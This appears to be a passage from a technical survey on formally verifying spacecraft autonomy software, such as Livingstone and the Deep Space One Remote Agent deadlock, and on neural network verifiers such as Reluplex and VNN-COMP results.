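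The search order greatly affected how quickly PathFinder found an error. PathFinder processed about 50 states a minute on a workstation of the time. Depth-first search reached its first subsumption error after 8,648 states and nearly three hours. Breadth-first search found one after 154 states, in about four minutes, because a sequence of three events was enough to cause it. Another strategy first explored the states where Livingstone had the fewest candidates, on the theory that a short list is more likely to omit the true one. It also needed 154 states, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer it to breadth-first search.

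One of the five subsumption errors came from the badly set fault ranks that kept the X-34's stuck-open solenoid valve off Livingstone's list. The ranks are part of the model, but the mistake matters only when an engine uses them to order or limit its search. A model checker that treats all faults as equally possible would not detect it.

The other cause was a programming error in an earlier version of Livingstone. In a baseline scenario, SV31 stuck open just after its open microswitch had broken, and PathFinder reported that none of Livingstone's ten candidates matched. When Lindsey and Pecheur replayed the same events without PathFinder, Livingstone returned a different list of eight. Livingstone did not fully restore its internal constraints when it went back to a saved state, so its later diagnoses started from corrupted data. The developers fixed this in a new release. The error affected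 only runs that restored a saved state and may never have mattered in operation, but it contradicts the assumption that developers can verify an engine once and then trust it.

### A simulator with the same blind spots

PathFinder's simulator was a second copy of Livingstone, and in these experiments it used the same plant model as the copy under test. This looks circular, because if the model leaves out leaks, the simulator never produces one and the test can't reveal that Livingstone would fail to diagnose it.

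Lindsey and Pecheur reply that sharing the model lets them test the engine separately from the model, by assuming that the model is perfect and checking whether the engine then diagnoses correctly. The engine can still fail, because it receives only the readings and cuts its search short. The shared model also provides a simulator with almost no extra work when no other exists. PathFinder found both the checkpointing error and the badly set ranks with a shared model, which supports this reply. But Lindsey and Pecheur accept that differences between the model and the plant are a main source of problems in such applications, and this version of the test cannot find them. They were studying how to connect CONFIG, a separate simulator from NASA's Johnson Space Center. They expected a more realistic simulator to be slower and perhaps unable to return to saved states.

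Bozzano, Fall and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller*, use separate models to generate fault scenarios and to simulate them. ROSACE is a public benchmark based on the control of an airliner's height and speed. A model checker works on a simplified version with linear flight dynamics and generates scenarios that cover every combination the engineers have asked for. A simulator with the full non-linear dynamics then runs each scenario, and automatically generated monitors check the requirements. A mistake in the linear model can lead to a poor choice of scenarios, but it does not affect how the simulated aircraft responds to them.

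The fault-handling part of this system is much simpler than Livingstone. Each quantity has three sensors, and a voter discards a reading that disagrees with the other two. With one faulty sensor in each affected group, the controller still met all four of its requirements, such as settling at the commanded vertical speed in time. With only one sensor per quantity, moderate noise or a slow drift was enough to violate two of them. On this single-sensor version, the method gave the same verdicts as ordinary simulation, so its demonstrated advantages are less manual work and a guarantee that no requested combination is missing. The engineers still supplied the list of faults, which contained only noise and gradual drift, and neither the model checker nor the simulator could add other kinds of failure.

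## What has verification found in spacecraft autonomy software?

In May 1999, NASA put an AI system called the Remote Agent in control of the Deep Space One spacecraft. Two years earlier, researchers had model checked part of its software and found several errors. In flight, the Remote Agent stalled because of the same kind of error in a part that nobody had model checked. The case is good evidence that model checking finds errors that matter, but it also shows that checking one part of a system does little to protect the rest.

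The Remote Agent had three main parts. A planner took goals, such as photographing an asteroid, and produced a timed plan of activities. An executive turned the activities into commands and monitored their progress. The third part, Livingstone, diagnosed failures and suggested recoveries. A single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's ordinary fault protection could switch off the whole Remote Agent. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that this tight control helped persuade the Deep Space One project to accept the experiment.

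### Checking the executive with SPIN

The executive ran many tasks at once, and these could conflict, as when one task needed the camera on while another was trying to turn it off. Each task therefore had to record a lock in a shared table for every condition it needed. A locked condition could still fail, so a background program called the daemon compared the table with a database of what was currently true on the spacecraft. The daemon slept until the table or the database changed. If a locked condition had failed, the daemon interrupted the tasks that depended on it.

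Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, describe how they checked this code with SPIN in April and May 1997. They had two requirements. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and whenever a locked condition fails, every task that relies on it must eventually stop. The second is an LTL property of the form

G (*broken* → F *informed*).

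The group first had to write a model by hand. They reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 lines of PROMELA, SPIN's input language, and limited the number of tasks and conditions. This took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks. The verification took about one more week, although SPIN needed at most 20 seconds and 7 megabytes of memory to check each version of the model. These versions had between 3,000 and 200,000 states.

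Verification found five errors in the Remote Agent. One violated the rule about releasing locks, three violated the rule about stopping tasks, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The later journal paper, *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, Lowry and Penix, 2001), counts all five as concurrency errors, but only the first four came from tasks interleaving in unexpected ways. The Remote Agent's programmers said that they probably would not have found the errors otherwise, and that one error revealed a major design flaw.

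The lock-release error occurred when the daemon interrupted a task that was about to release a lock, and the task ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had foreseen such interruptions and protected all the code against them except the release itself.

Nobody proved that the simplified model kept every error in the Lisp program, so SPIN could not show that the executive was free of errors. But every error SPIN found in the model was also in the Lisp code, which made the model useful for finding bugs.

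### The deadlock in flight

The Remote Agent team relied on conventional testing to qualify the software for flight. The most realistic test equipment was scarce and slow, and one machine allowed only ten tests in four weeks. The engineers therefore ran most tests on cheaper simulators, some up to seven times faster than real time. Nayak and colleagues report that they found and fixed over 800 bugs in six months.

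The Remote Agent took control of Deep Space One on 17 May 1999. At about seven the next morning, controllers noticed that it had not switched off the ion engine as planned. Its executive had stalled, but its other parts and the spacecraft were healthy. The spacecraft was 96 million kilometres from Earth, according to the journal paper. The team used the executive's low-level commands to gather information and then stopped the experiment, with about 70 percent of its objectives complete.

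The cause was in a loop that one of the executive's tasks ran. In simplified form, it was:

```
repeat:
    if saved_count = event1.count:
        wait for event1
    saved_count := event1.count
    signal event2
```

Each event has a counter that goes up by one whenever the event occurs. The task compares the counter with the value it saved earlier, so that it doesn't wait for an event that arrived while it was busy. A second task signals event1 and depends on event2 to continue. The deadlock needs one unlucky interruption:

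| Step | First task | Second task | Counter of event1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares the counts; both are 7, so it should wait | Running | 7 |
| 2 | Interrupted before it starts to wait | Signals event1 | 8 |
| 3 | Still interrupted | Waits for event2 | 8 |
| 4 | Waits for event1, which has already occurred | Waiting | 8 |

A signal wakes only tasks that are already waiting, so the first task misses it. From then on, each task waits for an event that only the other can signal.

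SPIN had found this pattern in the daemon in 1997. A condition could fail between the daemon's check for new events and its going to sleep, so the daemon slept without handling the failure. The researchers had suggested putting the check and the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code that the scheduler may not interrupt. The code that stalled in flight also lacked a critical section.

The race between the tasks had occurred thousands of times on the ground without causing a deadlock. This is weaker evidence against a deadlock in flight than it may seem, because the scheduler's timing depends on what else the computer is doing, which can differ between the ground and the spacecraft.

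A fuller check in 1997 would not necessarily have saved the experiment because, as Havelund and colleagues explain, the developers wrote the faulty code after that check had ended. The researchers were evaluating the method and had neither the assignment nor the resources to verify the whole executive. The error had little to do with artificial intelligence, and the planner and Livingstone kept working. Checks of the Deep Space One diagnosis models found minor bugs, but checking the planner's or Livingstone's models would not have detected a mistake in the executive's code.

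The team found the cause by late Tuesday afternoon and quickly wrote a patch. The project decided not to send it, because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was unlikely to recur in a short run. The team instead designed a six-hour scenario, which ran on Friday and met the remaining objectives. Before the flight, a board of senior project members had already rejected 18 of the 66 changes that engineers proposed, including six of the last ten, because any change to the program undermined the results of earlier tests. The engineers preferred a known bug they could avoid to a repair that might have unknown effects. A model checker can help by rechecking a changed model in seconds, but only if somebody updates the model to match the code.

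### A weekend with the source code

On the Friday of that week, the Remote Agent team gave the verification group at NASA Ames the executive's source code, without saying where the error was. The group decided to find it before the flight team returned on Monday. Some members read the code, extracted about 700 suspicious lines, and gave them to the others on Saturday without saying what they suspected. By Sunday morning, the second team had written a small model in Java, which a tool called Java PathFinder translated for SPIN. SPIN reported the deadlock that had occurred in flight.

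The group already knew that the failure involved communication between a planner process and an executive process, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997. Because their suspicion was so specific, they needed only about two hours to simplify the code. The experiment therefore shows that a model checker can confirm a suspicion quickly, but not that it can search a large unfamiliar program in a weekend.

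Even this small model relied on an unproved shortcut. Its event counter ran 0, 1, 2 and then back to 0 to keep the number of states finite. Three new events would therefore look like none, and a task in the model could wait when the real task would not. This can produce spurious counterexamples. The group later built a tool that abstracts the counters automatically and uses a prover to ensure that no behaviour of the original is lost.

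### Checking planners and their plans

A planner can fail by producing a wrong plan or no plan. Smith, Feather and Muscettola (2000) describe testing the Remote Agent's planner, which had billions of possible inputs and outputs. They considered it an open question how to measure test coverage, or even how to decide whether a plan was correct.

One approach is to check the domain model, the planner's description of the possible activities and the constraints on them. An engineer describes something that no plan should contain, and a model checker looks for a plan containing it that the model allows. For example, the European Space Agency's Mars Express points at Mars for science and at Earth for communication, and needs 30 minutes to turn. If the model left out the turn, the model checker could return a plan that goes straight from science to communication. The engineer would find the mistake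 without guessing which goals would lead the planner to produce such a plan.

Checking a planner's domain model covers only the constraints in that model. In *Validation and verification issues in a timeline-based planning system*, Cesta, Finzi and colleagues (2010) studied MrSPOCK, a planner that produces a rough schedule for Mars Express three months ahead. Its model contains the length of each activity and the rule that maintenance takes place at the farthest point of an orbit. A separate, specially written solver handles other rules, such as leaving two to five orbits between maintenance periods. Checking the model alone would flag plans that break the spacing rule, even though a correct solver never produces them, and would miss any error in the solver. Cesta and colleagues therefore used the model checkers NuSMV and UPPAAL to check finished plans as well as the model. UPPAAL can handle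 exact durations, which are very important in a schedule.

Checking a finished plan is much easier than finding one, because a program only has to test the plan against each constraint. A program that judges test results is called a test oracle. Smith and Feather wrote one for spacecraft planning software at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), and the 2001 Stanford symposium included a summary of the work on oracles for the Remote Agent's planner. According to NASA Tech Briefs (2001), the program passes or fails the planner's responses, reports how each constraint was or was not satisfied, and gives simple figures on which constraints the tests have exercised. With this program, engineers can judge far more plans than they could read themselves.

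An oracle can check only the plans that the tests produce, so the choice of tests matters. In 1998, the Remote Agent team chose tests so that every pair of parameter values occurred together in at least one of them. These tests uncovered most of the 211 planner problems the team reported in that period. In 1999, other work on the planner revealed more problems, which led to 22 further change requests. In nearly all of these cases, the planner worked correctly but ran out of time before finding a plan.

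Nayak and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. The testers had assumed that the spacecraft could turn in 20 minutes or less, but some turns took over an hour. The project had also shortened the main scenario from six days to two, which removed the slack between activities and made the planner's search harder. Some failures depended on a combination of three quantities, including how long the ion engine took to start and how soon the next navigation period began. If three quantities have ten possible values each, 100 tests can cover every pair of values but only a tenth of the 1,000 combinations of all three.

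For the final scenario, the team identified 25 moments at which a new plan would need a different structure, then ran 88 tests at, near and between those moments. The tests revealed two more bugs, and the team concluded that the planner would fail to find a plan at only about 0.5 percent of possible start times. They prepared a procedure for that case too. The 88 tests were probably more useful than a much larger number of random ones, but only people who knew the model very well could have designed them.

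In flight, the planner's search took a different path from the one the engineers had seen on the ground. They traced the difference to a file of asteroid goals that differed between the spacecraft and the test equipment. The planner had produced a correct plan for a problem it had never been given before. Nayak and colleagues reasonably count this as a demonstration of robustness, but the mismatch was also a mistake in preparation that two dress rehearsals had not revealed.

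Checking the domain model or judging finished plans would not have revealed the deadlock, because the executive stopped carrying out a good plan. If an engineer copies the oracle's constraints from the planner's model, the oracle will also lack any constraint missing from the model.

### Livingstone on a second spacecraft

On Deep Space One, Livingstone diagnosed only simulated failures, such as a camera switch that seemed to be stuck on. NASA's next flight test used Livingstone 2 on Earth Observing One, a satellite that had been in orbit since November 2000 and already carried an experimental onboard planner. *Livingstone Model-Based Diagnosis of Earth Observing One*, by Hayden, Sweet and Christa, describes the preparations up to September 2004, when engineers uploaded the software.

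The model was small, covering twelve components in two cameras and a data recorder. The engineers tested it on 17 scenarios, two of normal operation and 15 with a fault. A diagnosis passed if it included the simulated fault and every other candidate was also possible. All 17 scenarios passed when Livingstone 2 ran alone on a desktop tool, and 16 passed on a copy of the satellite's computers.

In the scenario that failed, the engineers simulated a fault in which a switch that lets image data through would not turn on. The planner's software commanded the switch on and then off again before the reading that should have confirmed "on" arrived. By the time Livingstone 2 received a reading, the switch was off, as commanded. In diagnosability terms, the delay had created a critical pair, because the readings were the same with and without the fault. The desktop test had no such delay, so its perfect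 score was little evidence that Livingstone 2 could diagnose this fault when readings were delayed.

Several results were ambiguous, as with the two-valve plant. When a camera's cover appeared to be stuck closed, either the cover or both of its position sensors could have failed. The satellite's processor was also so slow that Livingstone 2 had to stop before listing every candidate diagnosis, and on the flight hardware it returned a different double fault from the one it had found on the desktop.

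### Why operators did not adopt model-based diagnosis

Hayden and colleagues hoped their work would make adoption more likely, but it did not. Kurien and R-Moreno (2010), in *Intrinsic Hurdles in Applying Automated Diagnosis and Recovery to Spacecraft*, write that no spacecraft project later used Livingstone in operations or flew it again as an experiment. To their knowledge, no project had adopted any other model-based diagnosis system either. Their judgement carries some weight because they worked on both flight experiments.

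*Costs and Benefits of Model-based Diagnosis* (2008) examined whether the benefits of this approach outweighed its costs, compared with the usual ways of making a spacecraft robust. A 2010 paper by the same researchers takes a mission that has already flown and estimates the most that a perfect onboard diagnosis and recovery system could have been worth. It then identifies the events that must all occur before a real system provides any value. The researchers applied this method to the Mars Exploration Rovers and used the result to identify which of their own assumptions had been wrong.

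Onboard diagnosis helps with a fault only if the model includes it, the sensors reveal it, ordinary fault protection doesn't already handle it, the spacecraft has some way to recover, and waiting for engineers on Earth would harm the mission. As a rough example, if each of these five conditions held half the time, independently of the others, the system would help with about 3 percent of faults. The project would still have to pay for the model and its testing in full.

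Advocates of model-based diagnosis reply that the engine is reusable, and that hand-written rules and simple limit checks become unmanageable on a large system that keeps growing, such as a space station. Both points seem right, but most of the effort goes into the model. Hayden and colleagues say that gathering knowledge of the spacecraft usually takes the most time. They had the advantage of a satellite whose hardware no longer changed and whose operators had years of experience with it. On a new spacecraft, the design may still be changing while the modellers describe it.

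Another argument for model-based software is that conventional software makes mistakes because it doesn't consider the spacecraft's overall state. The usual example is Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Unfolding the legs probably jolted their sensors, and the software recorded the jolt as a landing and later cut the engines 40 metres above the ground. A program that compared this signal with the lander's height and speed could have rejected it. But an engineer would have had to include that relationship in the model, and could instead have added a one-line check to the conventional software.

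These replies mostly address what model-based diagnosis can do, whereas Kurien and R-Moreno ask how often a mission needs it. Their case looks strongest for a rover, which can usually stop and wait for instructions. It is probably weaker for a landing or an entry into orbit, where a late response can lose the spacecraft. Waiting can set a mission back even in calmer periods. Eleven days before the Remote Agent experiment, an anomaly put Deep Space One into a protective mode, and its team needed about a week to recover fully.

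### Planning on Mars since 2023

Planners have done better than diagnosis systems. The Perseverance rover's team began using On Board Planner in regular operations on 5 October 2023. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) explain in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that people on Earth previously fixed the times of the rover's activities in advance. The planner now adjusts the schedule to current conditions and to how long each activity actually takes, which has significantly reduced idle time. Aerospace America (2026) reports in *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s productivity* that the planner raised scientific productivity by more than 10 percent.

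This difference in adoption fits Kurien and R-Moreno's way of counting value. Activities finish early or late every day, so a planner can save time every day, but a diagnosis system is useful only when something breaks. The productivity figure is a reason to use the planner, but it doesn't measure how thoroughly anyone has verified it. A planner could save time on most days and still occasionally produce an unsafe schedule.

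In December 2025, JPL also tried a learned component for planning the rover's routes, running it on Earth rather than on board. Claude, Anthropic's large language model, chose the waypoints for two drives. The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). The model analysed orbital images and slope data, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* adds that Claude built the route from ten-metre segments, criticised and revised its work, and wrote the commands in the rover's own language.

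Before sending anything to Mars, the engineers reviewed the route themselves and ran the commands through a simulated copy of the rover, checking over 500,000 variables, including the rover's predicted positions. This is closer to using a test oracle than to verifying a planner. If people and a simulator check every plan before the rover follows it, nobody has to prove that the language model always plans well. A team on Earth has time for these checks, but there often isn't enough time when a spacecraft plans onboard.

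The number of variables reflects how much detail the engineers could examine in a simulated drive, not how many situations they tried. A simulator also cannot reveal a hazard that is missing from its terrain data. JPL states that the model used the same images and data as human planners, but Anthropic says it had not seen images from the rover's own cameras. Those images showed sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor more clearly, and the engineers adjusted the route there. Anthropic describes the change as minor, and it may have been, but sand is a serious hazard for a rover. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

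## Can neural networks be formally verified?

Researchers can now prove useful properties of small networks that take a few numerical inputs. For networks that interpret images or text, they can prove only narrow properties, and often nobody can write down the property that matters. Engineers at JPL could check each AI-planned drive on Earth before the rover carried it out, but engineers would have no time to check the outputs of a network that controls an aircraft in flight.

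A trained network is an exact mathematical function. Each layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple non-linear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(*x*) = max(0, *x*), which outputs the larger of zero and its input. If *V*ᵢ is the list of values in layer *i*, *W*ᵢ its weights and *B*ᵢ its constants, then

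*V*ᵢ = ReLU(*W*ᵢ*V*ᵢ₋₁ + *B*ᵢ).

These matrices contain nothing that a person can compare with the plant, so verifiers treat the network as a function *f* and check only whether *f*(*x*) is in an allowed set *Y* for every input *x* in a region *X*. A counterexample is an input in *X* whose output is outside *Y*. SPIN checks states one by one, but *X* usually contains far too many inputs for that.

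### Bounding and splitting

A verifier is sound if everything it claims to have proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it settles every question with either a proof or a counterexample.

The simplest sound method is interval propagation. It works through the network layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit could have. Consider a tiny network with inputs *a* and *b*, both between 0 and 1, and the output

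*y* = ReLU(*a* − *b*) + ReLU(*b* − *a*).

Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU outputs between 0 and 1, and *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but loose, because *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* have opposite signs, so the two ReLUs can't both output 1. Interval propagation loses that connection, so it is incomplete.

Splitting each ReLU into its two linear cases recovers the bound on *y*. A ReLU passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If *a* ≥ *b*, the first ReLU outputs *a* − *b* and the second outputs 0. If *a* < *b*, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs *b* − *a*. In both cases *y* is at most 1.

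Linear bound propagation is a compromise that bounds each unit above and below by linear functions of the inputs instead of by constants. When the input *x* of a ReLU ranges from a negative value *l* to a positive value *u*, the output never rises above the line *u*(*x* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*). Here the two upper bounds are (*a* − *b* + 1)/2 and (*b* − *a* + 1)/2. They sum to 1, so this method also proves that *y* is at most 1, without splitting.

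The linear bound can't prove a slightly harder property, that *y* never exceeds *a* + *b*, because it allows *y* to be 1 when both inputs are 0. Splitting can prove it, because *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* are both at most *a* + *b*.

| Method | Upper limit proved for *y* | Upper limit proved for *y* − (*a* + *b*) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | 2 |
| Intervals on each quarter of the input square | 1 | 1 |
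| Linear bounds | 1 | 1 |
| Splitting the ReLUs | 1 | 0 |
| True maximum | 1 | 0 |

Splitting every ReLU into its two cases is a complete method, because each combination of cases leaves a linear problem that standard methods can solve. But *n* ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that the verification problem is NP-complete by showing how to build a network that represents any logical formula of a standard kind. Every known complete method therefore takes exponential time on some networks.

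Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The verifier first computes bounds for the whole problem. If they prove the property, it stops. Otherwise it splits the problem in two, computes tighter bounds for each part, and keeps splitting only the parts that remain undecided. This resembles abstraction in model checking because the bounds allow some outputs that the network can never produce, and each split removes some of them.

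A verifier can also split the input region, as in the second row of the table. This works well with five inputs. For an image with 150,528 values, cutting the range of each value once would produce 2¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ parts, so verifiers usually split ReLUs in image networks instead.

Reluplex showed in 2017 that a verifier can avoid splitting most ReLUs into their two cases. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems, and temporarily allows a ReLU's input and output to be inconsistent while it searches for a counterexample. It then repairs the inconsistencies one at a time, and splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split about 10 percent of the ReLUs, the bounds left only one possible case for each of the others. Reluplex answered all eight questions in a simple test, while the best of five general-purpose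 solvers answered three within four hours.

### Collision avoidance for drones

Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex for ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its advice is "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong one (3 degrees per second). The designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of over 2 gigabytes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) notes that a current flight management computer has about 512 megabytes of memory.

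As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs, that together take up less than 3 megabytes. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height determine which network to use. That network receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds, and gives each of the five possible pieces of advice a score. The system then chooses the advice with the lowest score.

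Earlier versions of the system had gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a simulation can't exclude a mistake between the points it samples. Reluplex covered whole regions of inputs. Some of its results were:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks checked |
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a fixed threshold | Proved for 41 networks; no answer for 4 |
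| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network; false for 35 |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the one network checked |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the one network checked |

The last counterexample revealed a real mistake. The network's advice differed from the table it was supposed to reproduce, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain it. The 35 counterexamples in the third row were harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn when the intruder is already far away. The team decided that this was acceptable, so the error was in the property rather than the networks. People can misjudge what to require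 of a network even when it has only five inputs and each has a physical meaning.

The proofs were also slow, and the second row alone took about 110 hours of computation. Each property concerns a single piece of advice, so none of the proofs shows that a drone following the advice will avoid a collision.

### What verifiers could do by 2026

Verifiers now perform much better on these networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools each settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions under a limit of 116 seconds per question. These included the question about strong turns on which Reluplex had timed out.

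The competition's main track had 24 sets of problems, compared with the 16 that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe for the year before. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 percent. Its results on six of the sets show how much the difficulty varies:

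| Task | Parameters in each network | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
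| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall figure depends heavily on the choice of problems. Nearly a third of them concern the tiny sentence classifiers, and without those the winner's share falls to 91 percent. Other sets exclude problems that a simple method can solve. One set has 60 problems about image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. The organisers chose these problems to include many slow cases, and α,β-CROWN settled 38 of them.

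Size alone is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that exact verification is intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. The VGG-16 results contradict this as a general rule, although some of those 18 properties allow only a single pixel to change. The transformers are two thousand times smaller than VGG-16, yet the verifier left more than a third of their problems unsettled. In these problems every pixel could change, and transformers contain more kinds of non-linear operation than ReLU networks. The size of the region a property covers and the operations the network uses seem to matter at least as much as the number of parameters.

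The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, settled 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The competition recorded no incorrect results for it, but the scoring can't detect every false proof.

### Errors in the verifiers

In the competition, a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. Even so, eight of the thirteen tools in the main track gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one such answer, nnenum gave 58, NeuralSAT gave 94 and a new tool called Agate gave 955. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as wrong verdicts. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. An invalid counterexample is much less dangerous than a false proof, which could persuade someone to use an unsafe network.

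False proofs are also harder to detect. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When two tools give different results, the organisers accept a reported violation if the tool supplies a valid counterexample. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof earns full points.

For example, on the vision transformer problems, a tool called ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties, against 123 for the winner. The people who set these problems had already removed most of those with known counterexamples, so the other tools had little chance of contradicting ACT. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on other problem sets, so there is some reason to doubt its perfect score here.

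Two sets of problems test for such errors directly. One consists of networks converted from logical formulas with known answers, and the other contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. A more general solution would be to require a certificate for each proof, as the hardware model checking competition does. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal.

Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different answers. A network whose output is close to the limit may therefore satisfy the property in the proof and violate it on the aircraft. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated error and restarted from the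 original equations when the error grew too large, but Katz and colleagues state that this does not guarantee soundness.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could earn points for "violating" a property that another had correctly proved. Since 2026 the input must meet the limits exactly, and the organisers check the output by running the network on a fixed version of a standard program. This makes the verdict reproducible, but a different processor could still round differently. Engineers can reduce the risk by proving a stricter limit than they need, or by using a verifier that allows for rounding, as the developers of PyRAT say theirs does on ordinary processors. Rounding looks like the easiest limit on neural network verification to manage.

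### A network in a loop with its plant

A neural network controller's commands change the plant's state, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. To show that a drone avoids collisions, a verifier must follow this loop. Reachability analysis starts with the set of possible initial states, calculates every command the controller could give for them, and then calculates every state the plant could reach next. It repeats this for each control step and checks that no set includes an unsafe state.

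Symbolic model checking also follows sets of states in this way, but here position and speed vary continuously. The verifier usually cannot calculate the exact set of states the plant can reach, so it uses a simpler shape that contains it. If the shape avoids the unsafe states, so does the plant. If the shape includes unsafe states, the plant may be able to reach them, or they may all lie outside the exact set.

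The extra space can grow at every step. Suppose an aircraft on a taxiway is *x* metres from the centre line, and at each step a small network moves it back by

*N*(*x*) = ½ReLU(*x*) − ½ReLU(−*x*).

This equals *x*/2, so the distance halves each time. If *x* starts between −1 and 1, interval propagation finds that *N*(*x*) lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Subtracting one interval from the other gives a new position between −1.5 and 1.5, and repeating the step gives one between −2.25 and 2.25. The calculated range keeps growing even though the aircraft is approaching the centre line, because the intervals don't record that a large *x* always produces a large correction. Tools such as CORA and NNV use shapes that preserve some of these dependencies.

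With exact sets, the aircraft is within 0.5 metres after one step. That range lies inside the one it started from, so the aircraft stays within the original range however long it taxis. When a verifier can't find such a set, its result covers only the steps it has calculated, like a bounded search.

An alternative is to propose a safe set and prove that no step leads out of it. This is the step check of induction, applied to continuous states. One set of competition problems combines the plant's dynamics and the controller in a single network for this purpose. The leading tools settled all 12 problems, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. Two tools also settled all 80 problems in another set, on the stability of a quadrotor drone that moves in two dimensions. But these systems have at most six state variables, and in the quadrotor problems a second network models the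 drone's dynamics, so a proof applies to a real drone only as far as that network is accurate.

Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have also used reachability analysis to prove collision avoidance for two simplified, open-source relatives of the ACAS networks, one for horizontal and one for vertical manoeuvres. This goes further than Reluplex, which checked single pieces of advice. However, the horizontal version fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, which makes the problem much smaller than the one a real drone faces. Christensen and colleagues also cite a comparison of verification methods for collision avoidance that found no tool both complete and able to handle large problems. The Safety Net design they study instead corrects a network's known mistakes with a lookup table.

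### No formula for a pedestrian

ACAS Xu's inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can describe "an intruder directly ahead" with a few inequalities. When the input is a camera image, nobody can write "this image contains a pedestrian" as a formula over its pixels. If engineers had such a formula, they would have little reason to train a network to recognise pedestrians.

Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. A network is locally robust at an image *x* if it gives the same label to every image *x*′ in which no pixel differs from *x* by more than a small amount *δ*:

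‖*x* − *x*′‖∞ ≤ *δ* implies label(*x*′) = label(*x*).

Local robustness matters because changes too small for people to see can cause networks to misclassify images. But it doesn't ensure that the labels are correct, since a network that labels every image "no pedestrian" is perfectly robust. The property also covers only images very close to the chosen ones. If the pedestrian takes one step to the side, many pixels change by far more than *δ*, and the proof no longer applies.

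The permitted changes are often very small. In the transformer problems, each colour value can change by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Another set covers movements of an indoor robot's camera, which are more realistic, though some are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The best tools settled 99 of those 100 problems, but that result provides almost no information about a robot that drives across a room.

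Larger changes are harder to tolerate. Kaulen trained classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a method intended to make them provably robust. For changes of up to 2/255, one network labelled 84 percent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the label was both correct and robust for 66 percent. For changes of up to 8/255, the corresponding figures for the same design were 57 and 35 percent.

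Katz and colleagues also define global robustness, which requires similar outputs for every pair of similar inputs, not just for inputs near selected points. They check it with two linked copies of the network, much like the twin model for diagnosability. In 2017 they could prove it only for small networks. Proving global robustness would still not establish that the network's labels are right.

Engineers can avoid part of the problem by verifying networks whose inputs have a physical meaning, though this doesn't help with systems that depend on a camera. Collins Aerospace supplied the competition with networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts from sensor data. Some of the properties to be verified require the estimate to move in only one direction as certain readings shift, which an engineer can justify from the physics. Several tools settled all 62 problems.

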